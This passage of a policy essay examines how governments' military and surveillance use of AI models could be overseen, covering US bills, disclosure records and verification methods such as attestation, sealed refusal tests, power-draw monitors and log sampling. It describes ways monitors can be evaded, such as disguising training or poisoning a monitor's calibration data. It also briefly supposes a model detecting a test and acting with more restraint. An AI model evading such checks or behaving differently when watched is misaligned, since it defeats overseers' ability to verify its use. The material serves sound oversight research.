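Gillibrand's bill would also bar the department from using AI to track American residents, map their contacts or assign them threat scores without their consent, with some exceptions for security threats. To select someone for investigation, officials would need express legal authority and a "lawful and documented predicate", a written reason that predates the search. That reason is the record needed in the case of the protest organisers. The ban would protect only citizens, permanent residents and others whom American law treats as "United States persons", so a foreign student who organised protests would have less protection. The ban also wouldn't bind the FBI, which isn't part of the department.

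The reporting duties in these bills mostly concern threats to the models. Gillibrand's bill would give contractors 72 hours to report stolen weights or poisoned training data, and seven days to report new vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model. It doesn't list misuse by the department as an incident. The reports would go to Cyber Command and an NSA centre, among others, and the department would notify two committees of Congress. A second bill, which Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks proposed in October, would make large AI contractors disclose who has access to their weights and certify every 90 days that their information remains accurate, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). It would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. If that threshold refers to money committed rather than the contract's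 ceiling, OpenAI's 2025 award would fall far below it.

A House draft would do more to reveal deliberate misuse. According to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, it would protect troops, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors who disclose problems. An engineer who saw an unlawful list could then report it through an official channel, though the draft defines what it covers mainly as system failures and weaknesses.

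The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require autonomous weapon systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses, Liang reports. Another Senate bill, S. 4682 (U.S. Congress), also covers the actions of human operators, so that investigators can review a strike afterwards. A language model's "logic" is difficult to record, because no written rule produces its answers, and an explanation it gives afterwards may not be the real cause. Records of the inputs, the output and the officer's response are more dependable. The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival proposals. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June lists profiling and predictive analytics among the risks to address. In the annual intelligence bill, a committee accepted Senator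 Mark Kelly's provisions on transparency about AI in potentially lethal decisions, according to Gila Herald's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*.

None of these proposals was law by late November. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on the final defence bill. Even if all the proposals passed, no foreign body would receive anything.

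Congress may also struggle to get the records that exist. On 20 November President Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the White House before they answer congressional inquiries, and to withhold communications that it considers privileged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). A company that disobeys could lose its contracts. Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of both chambers in January, but privilege disputes can last a long time in court. Although the order doesn't make every usage log privileged, it gives developers a strong reason to let the White House decide what to hand over.

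The GAO survey that KJZZ reported suggests that other records may never have existed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that by April the department hadn't completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its own plan for responsible AI, and that its working council on the subject didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. An overseer who asks for a log and gets none can't tell from that alone whether someone is hiding it or it never existed.

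### The secrecy objection

An American defence official could reply that nearly every record on this list would help a hostile intelligence service. A list of versions and networks would show it where to attack. A record of connected data would reveal which cables and phones the NSA can read, filter settings would help an enemy get round the filters, and logs would identify the people under observation. Even a truthful account of limits could do damage, because if Beijing knew that a person must approve every shot, it might send more drones than the officers could handle. Deterrence also depends partly on an opponent's uncertainty about what a weapon can do, so publishing a model's failures could make an attack more tempting. If the United States disclosed all this, it could not expect China to do the same.

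Governments already publish a good deal about their military use of AI when it suits them. The Pentagon has named its suppliers for classified work and made its directive on autonomous weapons public, and its chief AI officer has spoken publicly about how Maven helps to plan strikes. Disclosing limits can also help deterrence, because a rival has more reason to strike first if it fears that an American machine might start a war by accident. Several nuclear-armed states have promised human control over nuclear use, which can reassure other states only if they know about the promise.

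Disclosure can also vary by recipient and date. Forethought accepts that some information will be kept from the public for national security reasons and would send it to several trusted bodies instead. Charnock and colleagues suggest summaries, confidentiality agreements and a delay before details about a model's family become public. A delay would suit a list of versions, since there is little reason to attack a model that the agency has retired. It would work badly for information about intelligence sources, which can remain useful for decades.

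These replies fail in the German case. If Washington told Berlin that it had broken into the telephone network, the operation would end, and summarising or redacting the records wouldn't help because the break-in itself is the secret. The objection mostly holds for operations against other states, and a proposal for foreign oversight that assumes otherwise is unlikely to succeed. The objection is much weaker for the protest organisers. The armed forces would lose no military advantage if people learned that an agency had ranked critics for prosecution, so secrecy there would mainly protect the officials responsible. Targeting records fall in between, since they are sensitive during a campaign and less so afterwards.

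### What could be disclosed, and what detection needs

The host government could give a foreign overseer some of this information without describing any operation. The table lists that minimum separately from the information an investigator would need to detect misuse.

| Record | Minimum for a foreign overseer | Needed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and networks | Number of versions, the commercial model behind each, month of last update | Every copy, with its fingerprint, location and operator |
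| Derivation and tests | Whether the model had further training; refusal rates measured after the last round | Training data; error rates on real tasks |
| Filters, tools and data | Whether filters are on; whether any version can search bulk data on residents | Every instruction and its earlier wordings; every database and permission |
| Contract terms | All limits on use, and the number of waivers | The full contracts and waivers |
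| Usage logs | Whether they exist, how long the agency keeps them, who reviews them | Requests, answers, users, and what happened next |
| Incidents and approvals | Yearly counts by type | Complete files, including the legal reasoning |
| Compute use | Share of all government use, in broad bands | Use by office and day |

The minimum set could expose a conflict between what a government says and how it has set up its systems, though it couldn't prove that anybody had misused a model. If the department promised not to monitor residents but disclosed a version that searches bulk data about them, an overseer could ask why. If it disclosed that it deletes logs after 30 days, nobody could later use them to reconstruct a strike like the one in Minab, and an official's assurance that the records show no misuse would carry little weight. Refusal rates would settle the kind of dispute that arose over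 OpenAI's contract, because a version that declines 5% of soldiers' questions when the public model declines 95% has minimal refusal rates, regardless of how the contract describes them.

The value of the minimum also depends on whether anyone can check the answers, because a government that was misusing a model would have strong reason to give false ones. The detection set would almost certainly stay inside the host state, with an inspector general, a court or a legislative committee. A foreign overseer could still ask which of those bodies has the right to see the logs, when it last used that right, and whether the agency refused. The answers would not reveal an operation, and if a government could not name such a body, the overseer would learn that nobody independent is looking at the logs.

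## How those records could be checked without disclosing secrets

Foreign officials would want to check a host government's answers about its models, while the government would want to keep its models, tasks and targets secret. Cryptographers have worked on this kind of problem for decades. According to Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and, without revealing the data, give another party the result and proof that it ran the right program on the right data.

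Researchers have recently applied this idea to AI, but mostly to a different problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. An office using a model to rank 5,000 protest organisers might need a few chips for an afternoon, so a method that works well for checking those large projects may be nearly useless for checking this kind of use.

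### Comparing fingerprints of models

A model's fingerprint is a short code produced by a hash function, a standard calculation that works on files of any size. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the code, so an agency can hand it over without giving away the model. The calculation is decades old, takes little computing power and in practice makes no errors.

If the code for an American agency's model matched the code for a model UK AISI had tested, the German government would know that the public ability scores apply to the agency's copy. But the agency could compute the code from a file it doesn't use. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a remedy. The server that runs the model computes the code from the weights it has just loaded, and the server's chip signs the code together with a record of the server's software.

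Fingerprints also stop matching after any further training, and a mismatch doesn't show how much has changed. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a statistical test for models that have been trained further. The tester gives the same prompts to the agency's model, its suspected parent and several unrelated models, and counts how often their outputs agree. If the agency's model agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any of the others, it probably descends from that parent. An overseer would then know which public model to use as a rough minimum for the agency model's ability, but would learn little about what it refuses.

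*DiFR* (2025) describes a test for subtler changes, which compares a model's output with what a trusted copy would have produced from the same random seed. The test could distinguish a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Either of these tests would require access to the agency's model or its recorded outputs, and therefore more cooperation from the host state than a fingerprint would.

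### Proof of what software ran

Suppose the Pentagon told the German government that one of its models always runs behind a certain filter. Hardware attestation could support that claim without German inspectors entering the building. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, then signs the list of fingerprints with a key derived from the secret number. The inspectors check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the fingerprints with the expected ones. They also send a new random number for the chip to include in its signed report, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.

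A valid report proves that particular software ran on a given chip at a given time and, with the method above, that it used particular weights. An operator who had removed the filter would produce the wrong fingerprints or no valid report. But if the operator ran an unfiltered copy on another machine, the report would show nothing wrong.

Commercial clouds already sell machines with this feature. Asad and Grunseid (2026), two employees of the vendor Confidential.ai, report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that protecting a model this way reduced its speed by 1% to 3% when they configured the software well, and by 30% to 40% with standard settings. Training was 10% to 13% slower. They did not test whether the protection withstands an attack.

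Physical attacks are the main worry on a classified network because the party being checked guards the building where the hardware is kept. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the makers of this hardware have tended to give up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. That is reasonable in a commercial cloud, where customers can rely on Amazon or Google to guard the building.

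The overseer also has to trust the chip maker not to help the operator cheat, since anyone with the maker's signing keys could forge a report. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so the German government would have to believe that none of them had secretly helped the US government, and China presumably wouldn't believe that. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with relying on chips, and warn that insecure chips may need replacing.

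### Tests in a sealed environment

Attestation also makes it possible to test a secret model with secret questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe what they believe is the first such test of one organisation's proprietary model with another's private questions. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyber attacks and self-harm. Staff from AVERI, an AI auditing institute, scored the answers. The procedure has six steps:

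1. Google publishes a dummy version of the model's interface, so that the evaluators can write their test program without seeing the model.
2. One side rents a machine that encrypts everything in its memory. It can switch the machine off, but has no other privileges.
3. Both sides ask the machine for a signed fingerprint of its software and check it.
4. Google uploads the model and the evaluators upload their questions, both encrypted.
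5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, but the machine allows the hidden parts to use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the machine runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

A government version could go through the same steps. A German evaluator could bring several hundred questions and receive only a refusal rate for each topic, rounded to the nearest 5%. Germany wouldn't see the model, and the Pentagon couldn't train the model on the questions beforehand. The result could contradict an official's claim that the version kept the public model's safeguards.

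The first test had gaps that would matter more between governments. Google's engineers couldn't easily rebuild the model from open components, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect some of the code. Google also owned the cloud and signed the attestation reports. Most of the people who wrote the paper work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software that managed the test. They cite Nvidia for a computing overhead below 5% and say legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck.

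Even a perfect sealed test covers only the copy of the model loaded for it, so the Pentagon could submit a cautious version and use a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check that the two match. The sealed machine publishes a signed statement that links the score to fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. A server that later offers the model to users compares the fingerprint of its own weights with the published one, and stops if they differ.

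The prototype ran a small, compressed Llama model on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. If each of EdgeRunner's 221 questions took 1,000 tokens, running them all would have cost about $13. A frontier model would cost far more, but computing costs are unlikely to stop a government from agreeing to such a test.

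A model tested in a sealed room might still detect the test and act with more restraint than usual, which is the problem Chupilkin's experiment raised.

### Checks on data centres

An overseer who can't enter a data centre could try to infer what its computers are doing from a physical measurement taken outside, such as their electric power use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI lacks an equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance.

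Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia chip and made 930 five-second recordings. A classifier told training, ordinary use and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. A classifier that hadn't seen the hardest disguise, which mixes small training updates with ordinary use, caught it 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%.

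*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no examples of cheating. It learned the pattern of the operator's declared work and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The monitor learns from a recording of declared work, so undeclared training in that recording can stop it from detecting violations. When Kimpson slipped about 90 seconds of training into the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor in one of his set-ups missed all of the training that ran alongside declared work. Testing it with ordinary training wouldn't have exposed the fault. An inspector would therefore need to control the machine closely while making the recording.

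Whole buildings are harder to measure. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a facility's main supply. The meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training at a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a day the meter caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. These are good results, but nobody has repeated them with a real data centre.

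Readings from such a meter could be evidence against an agency's claim that it hadn't retrained its model. They would reveal much less about how the agency uses the model, because ranking protest organisers and summarising radio manuals are both ordinary use. They can't reliably measure the amount of work either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that a power reading on one type of chip could, in the worst case, miss hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. It falls to 5.9% if inspectors can re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, but even that would be more than enough for the work on 5,000 people.

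The host state would also have good reason to fear the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which similar measurements revealed a model's design, its weights and even users' text.

#### Making a log that nobody can quietly edit

Checking a data centre's traffic comes closer to checking how its AI is used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device fingerprints all the data passing through and gives the inspector only the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility that both sides trust. If the operator has changed or deleted a record, it can't produce data that match.

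If the operator has falsified 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. The inspector doesn't need more checks as traffic grows. The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They assume that somebody monitors the building for hidden cables, and they don't address undeclared data centres.

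Fingerprints of the traffic can't show that the recorded model produced a recorded answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how to check this. The inspector's program runs the prompt again with the same model, settings and random seed, and counts the tokens that differ. Small rounding errors can make even unaltered answers differ, a problem DiFR addresses. If an agency had replaced an embarrassing answer with a harmless one, the count would be unusually high.

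These methods could all run inside the host state, for a domestic inspector. They would give that inspector a log worth reading.

### Sampling the logs

Someone still has to judge whether the recorded requests were misuse. An auditor with a security clearance can do this by reading a random sample, since 50 million prompts are too many to read. If one prompt in 10,000 is misuse, a random sample of 30,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one case, because the chance that all 30,000 are innocent is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. In general, if a share *p* of prompts is misuse and the auditor reads *n* of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

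At one minute per prompt, 30,000 prompts would take 500 hours, or about three months for one person. The method needs no new technology.

The auditor also has to recognise the misuse. If reviewers notice only half of the cases they read, the effective rate falls to one in 20,000 and the chance of detection to 78%. Missed cases are likely to be a serious problem for requests such as ranking taxpayers, which look harmless one at a time. The table applies the same formula to some of the earlier examples, each with a sample of 30,000.

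| Misuse in the log | Share that reviewers recognise | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 10,000 | All | 95% |
| 1 prompt in 10,000 | Half | 78% |
| 1 prompt in 10,000 | One in ten | 26% |
| 15,000 prompts about protest organisers among 50 million | One in ten | 59% |
| 200 prompts about a German telephone company among 50 million | All | 11% |
| Any number, on a network missing from the list | Any | 0% |

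Auditors can do much better with the same effort by sampling each office separately. Suppose the 200 prompts about the telephone company came from a specialist office that sent only 1,000 prompts. If the agency has 300 offices and the auditor reads 100 prompts from each, the sample from that office will almost certainly include at least one of the 200. For this to work, the log must record each user's office, and the auditor must choose the sample after the agency can no longer change the log.

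Sampling cannot cover a network that is missing from the agency's list. An agency that wanted to hide something would probably find it easier to leave a server off the list than to falsify millions of records. The auditor could compare the list with software licences, electricity bills, staff accounts and the developer's delivery records, but these checks could all miss a single copy of the model's weights on a few machines.

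Finding no misuse in a sample of prompts does not rule it out. If reviewers recognise every case and find none among 30,000 prompts, they can say with 95% confidence that misuse is below about one prompt in 10,000. That still allows for nearly 5,000 cases among 50 million prompts. Reviewers may also have many false alarms to investigate. If they wrongly flag 1% of the innocent prompts in a sample of 30,000, they will have about 300 false alarms and perhaps three real cases.

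### Inspectors, foreign staff and whistleblowers

The host state's own inspectors could do the audits and report to a foreign counterpart. For example, the Pentagon's inspector general could send a German oversight body yearly counts of the prompts and networks it had sampled and the violations it had found, without revealing any operation. But the inspector general applies American law, so these reports would be most useful on domestic surveillance, repression and the law of armed conflict, and wouldn't settle the German complaint.

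States have rarely accepted that kind of assurance in arms control. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* classifies 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements. In bilateral agreements, 58 of 61 mechanisms have the parties inspect each other. In multilateral agreements, 53% do so, 26% use a body that the treaty created, and 21% use an existing outside body. None of these arrangements has inspectors check their own government.

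A foreign expert with a security clearance could join the domestic auditors. American agencies already work with allied officers who hold clearances. The expert could confirm that the auditors drew a random sample, read it carefully and understood it. However, the United States would choose whom to clear, and it can mark documents as closed to all foreign nationals. The most sensitive logs would probably carry that marking.

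The expert would also have to keep the contents secret. A useful compromise might be to agree beforehand that the expert could report only "I saw everything I asked for" or "I did not". An expert who repeatedly reported the second would warn Berlin that something was wrong without revealing what. This could fail if the expert didn't know what to ask for.

Whistleblowers can reveal a network that isn't on any list. Baker and colleagues consider protected channels for whistleblowers relatively simple and ready to use, but write that the channels' effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a research institute's overview of verification methods, notes that whistleblower programmes have helped expose misconduct in other sensitive industries.

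A programme that needs many analysts, engineers and lawyers is at greater risk of exposure than one run by a single official with a list. If each person who knows about a project has a 5% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 40% with ten people and over 99% with 100. The true figures could be much lower, because colleagues influence one another and the people chosen for an abusive project are probably more loyal than average.

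American law protects employees who take classified complaints to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees of Congress. An employee who takes them to a German regulator has no such protection and may well be committing a crime. A foreign overseer could instead ask how many complaints about AI the domestic channels receive each year, and how many of the people who complained later lost their clearances. If a department with over a million users reported no complaints for years, that would suggest staff don't trust the channel.

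### Why the originator must consent

Even a friendly official who learns something may not be free to repeat it, because intelligence services share information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without the supplying service's consent. Officials call this originator control, or the third-party rule. It exists because services share fewer secrets when they can't control where those secrets go.

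The rule can keep information even from the recipient's own parliament. The NSA had given Germany's foreign intelligence service lists of search terms to apply to intercepted communications, and in 2015 a committee of the German parliament demanded to see them. The government refused to hand them over without American consent and instead let Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge, read the lists and report on them. In October 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court sided with the government because disclosure could have damaged cooperation between the services.

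The same rule would apply to AI, so UK AISI could not share any findings on an American government version of a model unless Washington agreed. A German officer at an American command who saw a log of the operation against the telephone company would need permission from the government that had ordered the operation before telling Berlin. A report that combined American and British information would need consent from both governments.

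Consent to release findings is easier to get before anyone knows what they are. The parties could agree in advance on an exact form for the report, with entries for details such as the sample size, the number of violations by type and whether the auditors had full access. The originator would then have approved the release of every possible result. If Washington later refused to release a completed form, that would suggest a problem.

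### What a host state might accept

History gives some support to the objection that these methods are pointless because no state will let foreigners check its military AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty on biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets. In 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over two written limits that involved no inspections.

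States have nevertheless accepted very intrusive checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists hundreds of on-site inspections in the first years of START I, the treaty on American and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons. It also mentions 97 declared chemical weapons factories and over 700 nuclear facilities under international monitoring. Most of those nuclear facilities are civilian, so they are a weak precedent for classified networks, but START I covered working missile bases.

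START I was possible because each side wanted to see the other's missiles. The United States and China could make a similar bargain over AI, but Germany has no comparable military AI to open for inspection. It could offer other things, such as hosting American bases, sharing intelligence and buying American cloud services. It is unclear whether these would be enough, but Washington would give up less in a limited arrangement than in a general right of inspection.

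| Arrangement | What the host state would reveal | What a foreign overseer could check | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of each version | Which public model it matches, if any | Whether public ability scores apply | Fair |
| Sealed refusal test | A few percentages | Claims about safeguards | Fair, at first for retired versions |
| Yearly statement by domestic auditors | Sample sizes and counts of violations | Whether anybody independent reads the logs | Fair, if Congress wants the same audit |
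| Cleared observer with a fixed form of report | Audit methods, to one person | Whether the auditors had full access | Possible between close allies |
| Sensors or inspectors at classified data centres | Location and activity of the machines | Hidden training | Poor without reciprocity |
| Direct access to logs | Targets, sources and operations | Misuse itself | Very poor |

These prospects are judgements, since no government has publicly made such an offer, and they depend partly on unfinished technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. IAPS's summary of that report, published under the same title, describes a scheme that would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. *Mechanisms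 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. For classified networks, though, a host state is less likely to allow inspections than any other measure.

Testing could sensibly start with a retired government version. The Pentagon says it has moved its war work off Claude, so a sealed refusal test of an old copy of Claude Gov would reveal little about current operations. Anthropic could supply the weights, but the Pentagon would probably have to agree. The result wouldn't show how anyone had used Claude, but it could give the public its first measured comparison between a government version and the commercial model.
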